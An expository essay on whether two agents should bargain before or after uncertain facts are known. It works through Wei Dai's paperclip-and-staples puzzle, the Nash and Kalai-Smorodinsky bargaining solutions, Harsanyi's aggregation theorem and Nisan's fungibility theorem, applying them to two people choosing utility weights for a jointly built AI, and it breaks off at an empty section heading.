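# Bargaining before the fact: whether two agents should combine their interests through a policy they would have agreed in advance

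## The question and the terms it needs

Ex ante bargaining takes place before the parties know the facts on which their gains will depend, and ex post bargaining takes place once they know. Two fishing villages bargain ex ante if they agree in spring to pool the autumn catch, and ex post if they wait until the boats return to negotiate over the fish. The early agreement works like insurance and has the same drawback, because in autumn the village with full nets must give fish away and gets nothing for them that year. If it signed the agreement, most people would say that it owes the fish. A stranger question is whether it owes them when nobody signed anything, perhaps because nobody thought of it in time, but the village with empty nets argues that its neighbour would have signed if asked.

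### Paperclips, staples and a digit of pi

Wei Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, posed that question as a thought experiment. An agent wakes up as a paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Omega, an immensely powerful and perfectly honest figure common in such thought experiments, explains how the agent came to control a universe. Omega calculated the millionth digit of pi. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe capable of producing either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples and given it to a staples maximizer. But the digit was odd, so Omega made a universe capable of producing either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and gave it to the paperclip maximizer. In both cases, the universe can produce far more of what the other agent wants than of what the agent in control wants.

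The paperclip maximizer checks the digit and finds it odd. A staples maximizer then arrives and asks for the universe. It argues that the paperclip maximizer, before it knew the digit, would have wanted to commit to a deal in which each gives the other control.

Suppose that neither agent has computed the digit and that each thinks it equally likely to be odd or even. The table lists what each agent can expect, in units of its own favourite object, under the four combinations of keeping control and handing it over.

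| What the agents do if they get control | Digit odd | Digit even | Paperclip maximizer expects | Staples maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Both hand it over | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Only the paperclip maximizer hands it over | 10²⁰ staples | 10¹⁰ staples | 0 | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ |
| Only the staples maximizer hands it over | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ paperclips | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ | 0 |

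If both agents hand over control, each expects ten billion times as much as if both keep it. They would still need some assurance about each other, because each does slightly better by keeping control whatever the other does. The two rows where only one agent hands over control show that each agent's best outcome is to receive the other's universe and keep its own. A commenter under Dai's post recognised this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each player gains by defecting although both would gain if both cooperated.

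The advantage of the exchange does not depend on even odds. If the paperclip maximizer gives probability *p* to an even digit, it expects *p* × 10²⁰ paperclips from a mutual exchange and (1 − *p*) × 10¹⁰ from mutual keeping, so the exchange is better as long as *p* is above roughly one in ten billion. The agent also does not have to value paperclips in strict proportion to their number to prefer the exchange. At even odds, each arrangement has a 50% chance of yielding no paperclips, and the exchange yields more when it yields any.

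Once the agent has checked the digit, *p* is practically zero. Keeping control yields 10¹⁰ paperclips and handing it over yields none. The 10²⁰ paperclips belonged to a universe that Omega did not make, and the staples maximizer has nothing else to trade. Given what the paperclip maximizer now believes, it would only lose by accepting the proposal, though whether this refutes the argument is disputed.

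A coin toss would have worked for most of this. But the digit of pi never had any physical chance of being different, and an agent with enough computing power could have known it all along. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that calculation alone could settle. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a follow-up to Dai's post, treats the digit as a "logical" coin flip and attributes the difficulty to timing. The agent has to choose a decision procedure before it has the resources to calculate the digit, but it will have them by the time the offer comes.

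### Two people building one AI

Dai also gave a more practical case, in which two people jointly building an AI have to negotiate its goals. They do not know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each person's aims. They could fix utility weights now, multiplying each person's utility by a set number and building the AI to maximize the sum. Dai expected such weights to look wrong once the builders saw what the AI could achieve. They could instead program the two utility functions into the AI separately and let it determine the weights later, when it knows more, using a formal bargaining solution. Dai mentioned a third option, in the spirit of the staples maximizer, which is to bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

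A reply to the post applied the problem to a single person. Someone with conflicting values could merge them now into one weighted average, or could treat them as separate selves until more facts are in.

The builders have an advantage over the paperclip maximizer because they can still choose when to bargain. Describing their options requires a few terms from bargaining theory.

### Utility, joint policies and the feasible set

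The mathematician John Nash laid the foundations of that theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, starts from a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will bring him either a Buick or a Cadillac. Suppose Smith can rank all such prospects, ranks them transitively, and meets a few further conditions of consistency. Then some function *u* represents his preferences and obeys

*u*(*p*A + (1 − *p*)B) = *p* *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) *u*(B),

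where the left side is his utility for a gamble that brings A with probability *p* and B otherwise. The right side is the gamble's expected utility: the utility of each result times its probability, summed. One can multiply *u* by any positive number, or add a constant to it, and it will represent the same preferences as before. Two people's utilities therefore have no common unit unless somebody supplies one. The equal entries in the table above come from counting paperclips and staples one for one, and they are no evidence that the two agents are equally well off.

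A joint policy is a rule for what the two agents together will do in every situation. "Whoever gets control hands it over" is a joint policy for Dai's agents. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a formal counterpart of the two builders, in which two players obtain a machine that will act for both. The machine's policy assigns a probability to each action it could take next, based on everything the machine has observed and done so far. Critch also allows the machine to draw a random number at the start to choose which policy it will follow permanently.

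Each joint policy gives the agents a pair of expected utilities, and the feasible set contains all the pairs they could reach together. The set is convex because the agents can reach any point on the straight line between two feasible pairs by randomizing, with suitable probabilities, between the policies that produce them.

The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the agents get if they reach no agreement. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) points out that each party can bring about disagreement alone by refusing, while any other point in the set requires everyone's consent.

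An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The efficient outcomes form the frontier of the feasible set, and utility weights pick out points on it. Critch proves that no alternative to a policy is better for both players if and only if the policy maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, for some non-negative weights that add up to one. The theorem does not determine which weights to choose, so the builders have to bargain over them.

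In these terms, keeping control in Dai's puzzle is part of an inefficient policy but leads to an efficient outcome if the digit turns out odd. Before anyone knows the digit, the four rows of the table are the corners of the feasible set, and the natural disagreement point, "Both keep it", is enormously inefficient. After the digit has turned out odd, the possible outcomes run from 10¹⁰ paperclips and no staples to no paperclips and 10²⁰ staples. The disagreement point is now the first of these, where the paperclip maximizer already has the most it can get. That outcome is efficient because making any staples would mean giving up some fraction of a paperclip.

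Strictly speaking, no bargaining problem remains ex post, because no feasible outcome is then better for both sides than disagreement. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, makes the existence of such an outcome part of the definition of a bargaining problem, and Nash also confined his theory to cases where one exists.

### Two bargaining solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and picks one outcome from the set. Nash's rule picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. If agent 1 gets *u*₁ from an agreement and *d*₁ without one, and likewise for agent 2, the rule maximizes (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

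Take two builders, Anna and Ben, and suppose that their AI could give Anna 60 units of utility if it worked only for her, or Ben 20 if it worked only for him, with every division of its effort in between. The frontier is then the straight line *u*A + 3*u*B = 60. Without an agreement each would build a weaker system alone, worth 12 to Anna and 2 to Ben. Leaving both at those levels uses up 12 + 3 × 2 = 18 of the 60, so the gains they can share satisfy

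(Anna's gain) + 3 × (Ben's gain) = 42.

If Ben gains *g*, Anna gains 42 − 3*g*, and the product of their gains is *g*(42 − 3*g*). This is zero at *g* = 0 and *g* = 14 and peaks halfway between them, at *g* = 7. Ben then gains 7 and ends up with 9, and Anna gains 21 and ends up with 33.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. It gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other got only its disagreement utility, and makes that fraction as large as the frontier allows. Anna could gain at most 42, with Ben left at 2, and Ben could gain at most 14, with Anna left at 12. The largest fraction both can receive is half, so Anna gains 21 and Ben gains 7, which again gives them 33 and 9.

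The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are always the same on a straight frontier, since each gives both sides half of their greatest possible gain, but they can differ on a curved one. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff rate *t* between 0 and 1, with disagreement worth nothing to either. The Union's utility is 1 − *t*. The candidate's is the square root of *t*, which makes it risk-averse. Nash's rule sets the tariff at one third, which gives the Union a utility of about 0.67 and the candidate about 0.58. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets it at about 0.38, which gives each side about 0.62.

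The disagreement between the two rules comes from their fourth axiom. In Demuynck's presentation, both rules satisfy Pareto efficiency, treat the parties alike when their positions are alike, and do not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. Nash's fourth axiom requires the choice to stay the same when only unchosen options are removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead require that neither party lose when the feasible set grows but each party's best attainable utility stays the same.

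Nash's rule also has a version for parties with unequal bargaining power, which raises each party's gain to an exponent equal to its bargaining power before multiplying. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, applies it to two parties dividing one unit along a straight frontier, and finds that if their bargaining powers add up to one, a party with bargaining power β receives β of the unit. If Anna had twice Ben's bargaining power, she would gain 28 of her possible 42, and Ben would gain about 4.7 of his 14.

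Bargaining power in this sense is different from utility weights. On a straight frontier, an AI that maximizes a weighted sum will work only for Anna if Ben's weight is less than three times hers, leaving Ben with 0, below the 2 he could have had alone. If Ben's weight is more than three times hers, the AI will work only for Ben. At exactly three times, every point on the line scores the same, so the weights do not determine which one the AI chooses. This is an extreme case of what Dai meant by weights that turn out wrong, because Anna and Ben would have had to choose them before knowing that the critical ratio was three.

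Both solutions recommend the full exchange in Dai's puzzle when applied before the digit is known. The two agents' positions are symmetric, so a rule that treats like positions alike must give both agents the same number, and the highest such number on the frontier is 5 × 10¹⁹.

### Bargaining early, and acting as if one had

Dai asked whether, if the staples maximizer is wrong, agents should also refuse to exchange control before they know the digit. That does not follow, because the two questions are separate.

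One question is whether to bargain early when one can. A version of the puzzle in the discussion under Dai's post raises this directly. Omega describes the set-up while the paperclip maximizer still lacks the computing power to find the digit, and offers to replace the maximizer with an AI that would later give up control. Accepting is a commitment, an act that settles now what an agent will do later, even if it would then prefer otherwise. In return, the paperclip maximizer gets a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips, provided that the staples maximizer would do the same in its place.

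The other question is whether to act as though one had made such a bargain when one did not. In Dai's original story, Omega announces the digit as soon as the agent wakes up, so the agent has no earlier chance to sign. The staples maximizer is appealing to a hypothetical commitment, which the agent never made but is supposed to treat as binding because making it would have been beneficial. Some agents would comply by design. An updateless agent follows the policy it judges best by its earlier beliefs, whatever it has learned since, and if those beliefs gave even odds to the digit, that policy may well include handing over the universe.

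A remark by Nash helps distinguish the two. He noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. The loser of such a draw gets nothing, as the paperclip maximizer would after giving up its universe, but the loser did agree to the draw and had a real chance of winning it.

The staples maximizer's argument depends on the premise that the early deal was worth making, so anyone who accepts the argument must accept that premise too. But someone can think the early deal was excellent and still deny that missing it creates a debt, just as a householder can think fire insurance is a good buy without owing premiums to a company that never insured the house.

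## The case for agreeing before the facts are known

Dai's agents gain so much from an exchange because, without one, whichever of them gets control keeps everything. Most people who put off a negotiation expect instead to divide what there is fairly once they know the facts, but even then, waiting can leave both sides worse off.

### Fair in each case and worse for both

Suppose two agents will be in either state A or state B, each with probability one half, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. In state A, the frontier of possible agreements is a straight line from (10, 0), where agent 1 gets 10 units of utility and agent 2 gets none, to (0, 1), where agent 2 gets 1 unit and agent 1 gets none. State B is the mirror image, with a frontier from (1, 0) to (0, 10).

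If the agents wait, either bargaining solution gives each of them half of the most it could gain, as on any straight frontier.

| Joint policy | State A | State B | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then apply Nash's rule | (5, 0.5) | (0.5, 5) | (2.75, 2.75) |
| All of A to agent 1, all of B to agent 2 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| All of A to agent 2, all of B to agent 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

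The agents lose so much by waiting because compromise takes far more from one than it gives the other. In state A, agent 1 gives up five units so that agent 2 can gain half a unit, and in state B agent 2 does the same for agent 1. Under the early agreement in the second row, agent 2 gives up 0.5 in state A and gets an extra 5 in state B, which is equally likely. The agreement is riskier, but these numbers are utilities, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

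The agents would also reach this agreement by applying Nash's rule in advance. The frontier of expected utilities runs from (5.5, 0), where agent 1 gets everything in both states, through (5, 5) to (0, 5.5). With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product of the two agents' gains is largest at (5, 5). The result is the same with a disagreement point of (2.75, 2.75), which is arguably the right one because an agent who refuses to sign in advance can still bargain later.

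An earlier example comes from Stuart Armstrong's post on the forum LessWrong, *If you don't know the name of the game*. Two players can split four euros 1–3, 2–2 or 3–1. One of them also has the option of receiving an aircraft carrier, in which case the other gets nothing. Once the players know who has this option, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives that player a half chance of the carrier and the other a half chance of three euros. Before they know, each player can therefore expect a quarter of a carrier plus 0.75 euros. If they agree in advance that whoever has the option takes the carrier, each can expect half a carrier.

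Armstrong concluded that case-by-case bargaining under either rule is inefficient when the players are uncertain which game they will play. A commenter called Perplexed complained that he had given no calculation, leaving readers to work out the expected 75 cents themselves. The two-state example supplies a calculation for both rules and shows that waiting can be worse for both sides. Perplexed also denied that the rules were at fault, arguing that a bargain struck after the coin has landed is efficient given what the bargainers know by then. On this view, efficiency is always relative to somebody's knowledge. Armstrong agreed that both rules are efficient within a single game, but maintained that they are not when players apply them to the parts of a larger one. The example is consistent with both positions and does not settle which point of view agent 2 should take once it is in state A.

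The inefficiency arises even without uncertainty. Armstrong extends the argument to several games in a row. If states A and B both occur, one after the other, splitting both gives each agent a total of 5.5, while trading one for the other gives each 10. The games must be independent, however. Armstrong's counterexample is a left shoe followed by a right shoe, where a player who has won the first will value the second more.

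The example does depend on the agents being unable to pay each other, and Dai's staples maximizer has nothing to pay with. If both agents had money, and a unit of money was worth a unit of utility to each, agent 1 could take all 10 units in state A and pay agent 2 five, and agent 2 could pay agent 1 five in state B. Each would then have 5 in both states without any early agreement.

Sometimes waiting wastes nothing, even without payments. Suppose the agents have no conflict in state A, so any agreement can give agent 1 its 10 units and agent 2 its 1 unit, while in state B they divide 10 units one for one. If they wait, Nash's rule gives (10, 1) in A and (5, 5) in B, so they expect (7.5, 3). If they apply the rule early, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, it gives (5.25, 5.25), because agent 2 now takes nearly all of B to make up for its small share of A. Agent 1 would rather wait. No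 early deal would be better for both agents than waiting, since (7.5, 3) is already on the frontier.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, identified the rules that avoid such conflicts over timing. A rule is linear if it gives the same result whether the agents apply it before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Myerson proved that a linear rule that always picks efficient outcomes must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that nobody lose by deciding early. An efficient rule that satisfies both concavity and Nash's fourth axiom, which says that removing unchosen options changes nothing, must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule equalizes the parties' gains on some fixed scale. Nash's rule is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian,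 so in some problems it must give someone a reason to wait, as it does for agent 1 here.

### One pair of weights for every state

Weighted sums also explain what goes wrong in the original example. The bargain (5, 0.5) in state A maximizes *u*₁ + 10*u*₂, and no other ratio of weights would select a point in the middle of that frontier. The bargain in state B maximizes 10*u*₁ + *u*₂. By waiting, the agents in effect count agent 2's utility ten times as heavily as agent 1's in one state and a tenth as heavily in the other. If agent 2 gives up 0.1 in state A, agent 1 gains 1, and if agent 1 gives up 0.1 in state B, agent 2 gains 1. Together these trades make each agent 0.45 better off in expectation, and the agents can keep trading until one of them has no utility left to give up.

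Critch's theorem about efficient policies and weighted sums has a forerunner in Armstrong's post, which another LessWrong author restated in a more general form. Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, considers a set of policies and a list of functions *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, each of which gives the expected utility of every policy to one party. The theorem has one condition, which is that the parties can mix policies by lottery. For any policies *p* and *q* and any probability γ, there must be a policy *r* such that

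*v*ᵢ(*r*) = γ *v*ᵢ(*p*) + (1 − γ) *v*ᵢ(*q*) for every *i*.

Then every Pareto-efficient policy maximizes *c*₁*v*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*v*ₙ for some nonnegative constants *c*ᵢ, not all zero. The parties can easily meet the condition by tossing a suitably weighted coin today to decide which policy to follow from then on.

With two agents, the proof can be done by drawing a line. Each policy is a point on a graph, with agent 1's expected utility, *u*₁, on the horizontal axis and agent 2's, *u*₂, on the vertical axis. These points form the feasible set, which is convex. If P is the point for an efficient policy, no feasible point lies above and to the right of it, because such a point would be better for both agents. This better region is also convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. The line passes through P, with the feasible set on one side and the better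 region on the other. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the better region, so its equation can be written as *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ = *k*, where neither weight is negative. Any policy with a weighted sum above *k* would lie on the same side as the better region, where there are no feasible points, so P has the highest weighted sum available.

In the two-state example, P is the corner (5, 5), and the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 10 works. Because P is a corner, many other lines also work. Any weights will do as long as neither is more than ten times the other, so the two agents could disagree a good deal about the weights and still endorse the same policy.

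For more than two parties, Nisan's *Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013) replaces the line with a hyperplane, its counterpart in higher dimensions. The proof covers only finite lists of values. It does not guarantee that an efficient policy exists, though one does if the set of attainable utilities is closed and bounded.

Armstrong's version adds that an efficient policy must maximize the same weighted sum in every state that might occur, which matters for timing. If a different outcome scored δ more in some state with probability *p*, switching to it in that state alone would raise the overall sum by *p*δ, but an efficient policy already maximizes that sum. Conversely, if both weights are positive, a policy that maximizes the sum in every state is efficient. A change that helped one agent without hurting the other would raise the expected sum, so it would have to raise the sum in at least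 one state, where it is already at its maximum.

This is why weights fixed at the start lead to consistent choices later. A machine that maximizes *u*₁ + *u*₂ and finds itself in state A will choose (10, 0), because every other division has a total below 10. The early plan prescribed the same choice, but the machine does not need to remember the plan or consider state B. Evidence changes its beliefs about which state it is in and what its actions will achieve, but not the weights. As Perplexed puts it, new information may change the agents' tactics but not their "notion of fairness". The argument assumes that the two agents share their beliefs; if they do not, the weights have to change as evidence comes in.

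Only the machine has consistent preferences here. Agent 2 has its own utility function and would still prefer half a unit to nothing in state A.

The theorem also assumes that each party wants to maximize the expected value of its function. Nisan applied it to a single person with several values, and a commenter replied with the case of someone who needs both food and water. With 100 units of each, this person survives for about 100 days. With 1,000 units of one, chosen at random, the expected amount of each rises to 500 units, but the person will die after a day. Food and water are only useful together, so neither expected quantity measures anything the person wants for its own sake. Two agents with utility functions of the kind Nash described do not have this problem, because each agent's function already represents its preferences between gambles.

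The theorem also does not supply the weights. Armstrong conceded that the players would have to bargain over them once, at the start, with no better method than the usual solutions. Dai went further and objected that the weights do not help the players choose a policy, since they have to find an acceptable policy before they can read its weights off the frontier.

### What Harsanyi assumed

The economist John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by a different argument in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out his aggregation theorem about the moral ranking of prospects for a group. It assumes that each person's evaluation of prospects and the moral evaluation all obey the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes ex ante Pareto: a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good morally, and it is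 morally better if it is also better for someone. It follows that one prospect is morally better than another exactly when it has the higher weighted sum of individual utilities.

Their proof turns on a comparison between two lotteries, which can be told with Anna and Ben from the previous section. Anna likes apples, Ben likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Anna gets an apple and Ben a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the other, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Anna has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither has any reason to prefer one lottery to the other, so by ex ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good. Let *V* be the moral value of an outcome, with Anna's fruit listed first, and set the value of two coconuts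 at zero. The moral evaluation obeys expected utility theory, so the two lotteries have equal expected values:

½*V*(apple, strawberry) = ½*V*(apple, coconut) + ½*V*(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of the combined outcome is the sum of two parts. In the first, Ben always has a coconut, so the moral ranking must agree with Anna's, and the value is her utility multiplied by a constant. The second is Ben's utility multiplied by another constant, and these two constants are the weights.

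Harsanyi therefore starts with a group that already ranks every prospect as coherently as a rational individual would. Armstrong and Nisan instead start with separate parties who want to waste nothing, and derive a common objective from that. When a commenter thought Nisan's theorem looked equivalent to Harsanyi's, Nisan pointed to this difference.

Nisan's conclusion is narrower in return, because its weights apply only to one efficient policy, chosen from one feasible set using one set of probabilities, whereas Harsanyi's apply to every choice the group could face. Dai pointed out in a comment on the post that a procedure can be efficient every time and still need different weights each time, as Nash's rule does in states A and B. Nisan replied that an agent that can commit itself and has probabilities for the situations it may face has only one choice to make, which is what policy to adopt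 for all of them. Nisan's argument thus uses early commitment in place of Harsanyi's assumption that the group has coherent preferences.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also mention critics who accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for uncertain prospects. The early deal in the two-state example might trouble them because both agents prefer it in advance, although it is certain to leave one of them with nothing. An outside observer might reasonably care about that, but the agents are bargaining on their own behalf, and each has already taken the chance of getting nothing into account.

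### News that arrives before the deal

Perplexed concluded that "sometimes what you know hurts you", then corrected this to say that the harm comes from what the other side knows. Economists call a closely related loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer (1971), *The Private and Social Value of Information*. In one passage, Hirshleifer asks how much a community of identical people should pay an outsider to tell them all, at the same moment, which future state will come about. He assumes they can do nothing with the news except trade on it. He answers that they should pay nothing, because they can only trade what they are going to have anyway, and the news does not add to it. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), which quotes the passage, objects that this defies common sense. The objection would be right if people could use the news to produce more or lose less, for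 instance by bringing in the boats before a storm.

If people face opposite risks, learning the outcome before they reach an agreement can do harm. Suppose the two fishing villages learn from a perfectly reliable forecast, before they sign their agreement, which of them will have full nets. That village no longer has any reason to sign. The number of fish is the same, but neither village can now insure itself, so a day earlier both would have paid to delay the forecast.

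In the two-state example, if the agents learn the state before they sign, they can only bargain over that state, and each agent's expected utility falls from 5 to 2.75. Each would therefore give up any amount of utility below 2.25 to learn the state after signing instead. Learning it then does no harm, and the agents need to learn it, because they cannot give agent 1 all of A and agent 2 all of B without knowing which state they are in.

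The early deal can fail even if only one agent is able to learn the state in advance. Suppose that agent 1 secretly does so. In state A it signs the early deal and gets 10, while agent 2 gets 0. In state B it makes an excuse and waits for the later bargain, which gives it 0.5 and agent 2 5. Agent 1 can then expect 5.25, and agent 2 only 2.5, less than the 2.75 it could expect if it had never offered to sign. If agent 2 suspected this, it would refuse the early deal, even if agent 1 in fact knew nothing, and each agent would expect 2.75.

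In Dai's story, Omega's announcement of the digit is news of this kind.

### Ties and remembered lotteries

A pair of weights cannot always replace the agreement it came from. Suppose that agent 2 could take all of state B without agent 1's consent, while state A still requires an agreement. The early disagreement point is then (0, 5), and Nash's rule picks (2.5, 5.25), which gives agent 2 all of B and splits A in half. This point lies on the straight segment of the frontier between (5, 5) and (0, 5.5), and the only weights that support it count agent 2's utility ten times as heavily as agent 1's. In state A, however, *u*₁ + 10*u*₂ equals 10 for every division. A machine that kept only the weights could therefore give everything in state A to either agent and score as well as it would with the agreed split. To keep the agreement, it has to store the split as well as the weights.

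Such ties are not rare where people can pay each other, although Armstrong called them rare and dealt with them by adding an unspecified tie-breaking method to his rule. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that if both parties have enough money to pay for any move between the available options, the entire frontier becomes flat. Both bargaining solutions then select the largest possible surplus, split equally. Equal weights would also lead to the largest surplus but would not determine who receives it, so somebody has to specify the split.

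The same thing happens when two people want the same indivisible object. If it is worth 1 to each of them and their weights are equal, giving it to either person scores 1, and so does tossing a coin. With unequal weights, the person with the larger weight always gets the object. No weights make the toss better than both alternatives, although Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule recommend the toss.

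The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi in 1967. A society might think it better to toss the coin than to hand the object to either person, because the toss gives both a chance. Expected utility theory rules this out because a lottery between two equally good outcomes can be no better than either outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Diamond for the objection that moral evaluation need not obey independence, the axiom behind this result.

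A commenter on Nisan's post discussed a version in which either Alice or Bob could have the last candy. The commenter suggested that the outcomes could include a coin toss, so that "Alice wins the candy in a fair toss" would differ from "Alice simply gets it" and could have a higher value. Nisan preferred to assume that the parties have a source of chance that none of them cares about, since the theorem requires that a lottery not change the value of its prizes.

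Bargainers can have a reason to toss the coin even if they see no special value in it, because neither will accept less than an even chance. But the toss raises a problem, which another economist, Mark Machina, illustrated in 1989 with a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin and her daughter wins. Her son reminds her that she preferred tossing a coin to simply giving his sister the treat, and says she should therefore toss again. If the mother relied only on giving the children's interests equal weight, she could not object, because another toss would score exactly as well as handing over the treat. She can tell him that he has already had his chance, but to do so she has to remember the first toss.

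Anna and Ben could avoid the son's argument by holding the lottery while they build their AI. Critch's machine can draw a random number at the start, and they could use that number to set the weights, with an even chance of tilting them very slightly towards either builder. If an indivisible good turned up later, the AI would give it to whichever builder the draw had favoured, and it would need to remember only its weights.

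## The case for waiting until the facts are known

Anna and Ben can get any efficient bargain they like by giving their AI a pair of weights, or a lottery over several pairs, but they have to know which bargain they want before they can set the lottery's odds. A commenter raised this objection under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that would act on humanity's combined wishes. The commenter granted that such a lottery works, but complained that the parties have to pick the outcome themselves and the AI only carries it out. Dai's case against fixing weights early is based on the same complaint.

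### The weights come last

Dai argued the case in the comments under *A fungibility theorem*, against Nisan and a commenter called Vaniver. Vaniver imagined pooling money with a partner to buy one ticket in a lottery for a koala, a lemur or a macaw. They can choose from three tickets, which have different chances of winning each animal and so different expected utilities for the two of them.

| Ticket | Vaniver | Partner | Sum |
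|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| b | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.90 |
| c | 0.64 | 1.86 | 2.50 |

Ticket c has the highest sum. Ticket b gives Vaniver only 0.02 more than c and gives the partner 0.62 less, so c would stay ahead until Vaniver's utility counted 31 times as heavily as the partner's. Rough weights are therefore good enough here. Vaniver suggested that the two could choose the weights without looking at the tickets, for instance by putting both utility functions on a common scale and weighting them by how much money each person contributed.

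Vaniver also worked through the case Dai had in mind, in which the parties bargain and can walk away. Suppose that not buying a ticket is worth 0.635 to Vaniver and 1 to the partner. Ticket b then brings them gains of 0.025 and 0.24, and ticket c brings gains of 0.005 and 0.86. The product of the gains is 0.006 for b and 0.0043 for c, so if they have to pick one of the two, Nash's rule selects b. Only weights of at least 31 to 1 in Vaniver's favour would support that choice. Vaniver has this much influence because he barely cares whether the two of them buy a ticket. As Vaniver admitted, the advantage would vanish if a ticket for an ibis went on sale and he desperately wanted an ibis. The weights would then have to change, even though neither person's feelings about the first three animals had changed.

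Dai compared two ways of building an AI to carry out a Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain. The builders could work out the bargain, derive the weights from it and program them into the AI, which would then recompute the same bargain. Or they could give the AI both utility functions and the bargaining rule. Dai saw no reason to use the first method. Vaniver agreed that nobody would need to in practice, and said the theorem shows only that it is always possible.

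The weights can be worse than redundant for Anna and Ben. Suppose they do not yet know how efficiently the AI will serve Ben. The frontier will be *u*A + *r* *u*B = 60, where *r* is equally likely to be 2 or 4. In either case, Anna can get 12 on her own and Ben can get 2 on his own. The table gives Anna's utility first.

| Joint policy | *r* = 2 | *r* = 4 | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then apply Nash's rule | (34, 13) | (32, 7) | (33, 10) |
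| Ben's weight less than twice Anna's | (60, 0) | (60, 0) | (60, 0) |
| Ben's weight between two and four times Anna's | (0, 30) | (60, 0) | (30, 15) |
| Ben's weight more than four times Anna's | (0, 30) | (0, 15) | (0, 22.5) |

Ties aside, every choice of weights leaves either Anna or Ben worse off than waiting would. Yet some early agreements are better for both than waiting. If the AI gives them (12, 24) when *r* is 2 and works only for Anna when *r* is 4, they expect (36, 12). A lottery with an 80% chance of weights that produce (30, 15) and a 20% chance of weights that produce (60, 0) would give them the same expectations, but they would have to decide that they wanted (36, 12) before they could choose those odds.

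Keeping the utility functions separate also preserves information. An AI that has both functions can form any weighted sum of them later, but it could not work out from the sum alone how much of a given total goes to Ben.

### Nisan's reply

Nisan replied that an agent able to commit itself makes only one choice, its policy, so there is only one frontier and the weights don't need to change.

An example under the *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* post supports this reply. An AI acting for two agents will have to choose either between X and Y or between Y and Z, with equal probability. X gives the agents utilities of (0, 4), Y gives (1, 1) and Z gives (4, 0). If the AI always protects whichever agent would do worse, it picks Y both times and each agent gets 1. If it maximizes the sum of their utilities, it picks X in one case and Z in the other, and each agent's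 expected utility is 2. Protecting the worse-off agent is therefore inefficient over the two choices together, even though it is efficient within each one.

Dai objected that a different prior (a set of initial probabilities) would produce a different frontier and call for different weights, so no single weighted sum could replace a bargaining procedure that works for any prior. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about Harsanyi. According to Mongin (1994), Sen denied that Harsanyi's theorems were a proper axiomatic basis for utilitarianism, partly because he wanted weights that stay the same when people's utilities vary.

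Nisan accepted that the right weights depend on the shape of the frontier and that the theorem does not help anyone find them. He also added a note to his post saying that a policy which looks like an improvement under today's beliefs may not have looked like one yesterday, and that it is unclear which beliefs an agent should use. Dai agreed that the weights can be found, with some caveats he thought unimportant. They concluded that part of their disagreement was only apparent, because an agent can act exactly as if it were maximizing a function without calculating expected values.

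Dai has the stronger argument about how to build the AI, but he does not show that its builders should wait until the facts are known to bargain. Anna and Ben could give the AI both utility functions and still tell it to apply Nash's rule to whole policies before it learns *r*. If they let it wait, their expected utilities are (33, 10) instead of (36, 12).

The best practical reason to wait is that bargaining in advance takes far more computation, a problem Nisan explicitly set aside. If 30 yes-or-no facts matter to the bargain, a complete policy has to cover more than a billion situations, while parties who wait have to bargain over only one. With weights, the AI would not have to plan for each situation in advance, but the builders would need at least a rough idea of the whole frontier to choose the weights well.

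### An early bargain that one side will refuse

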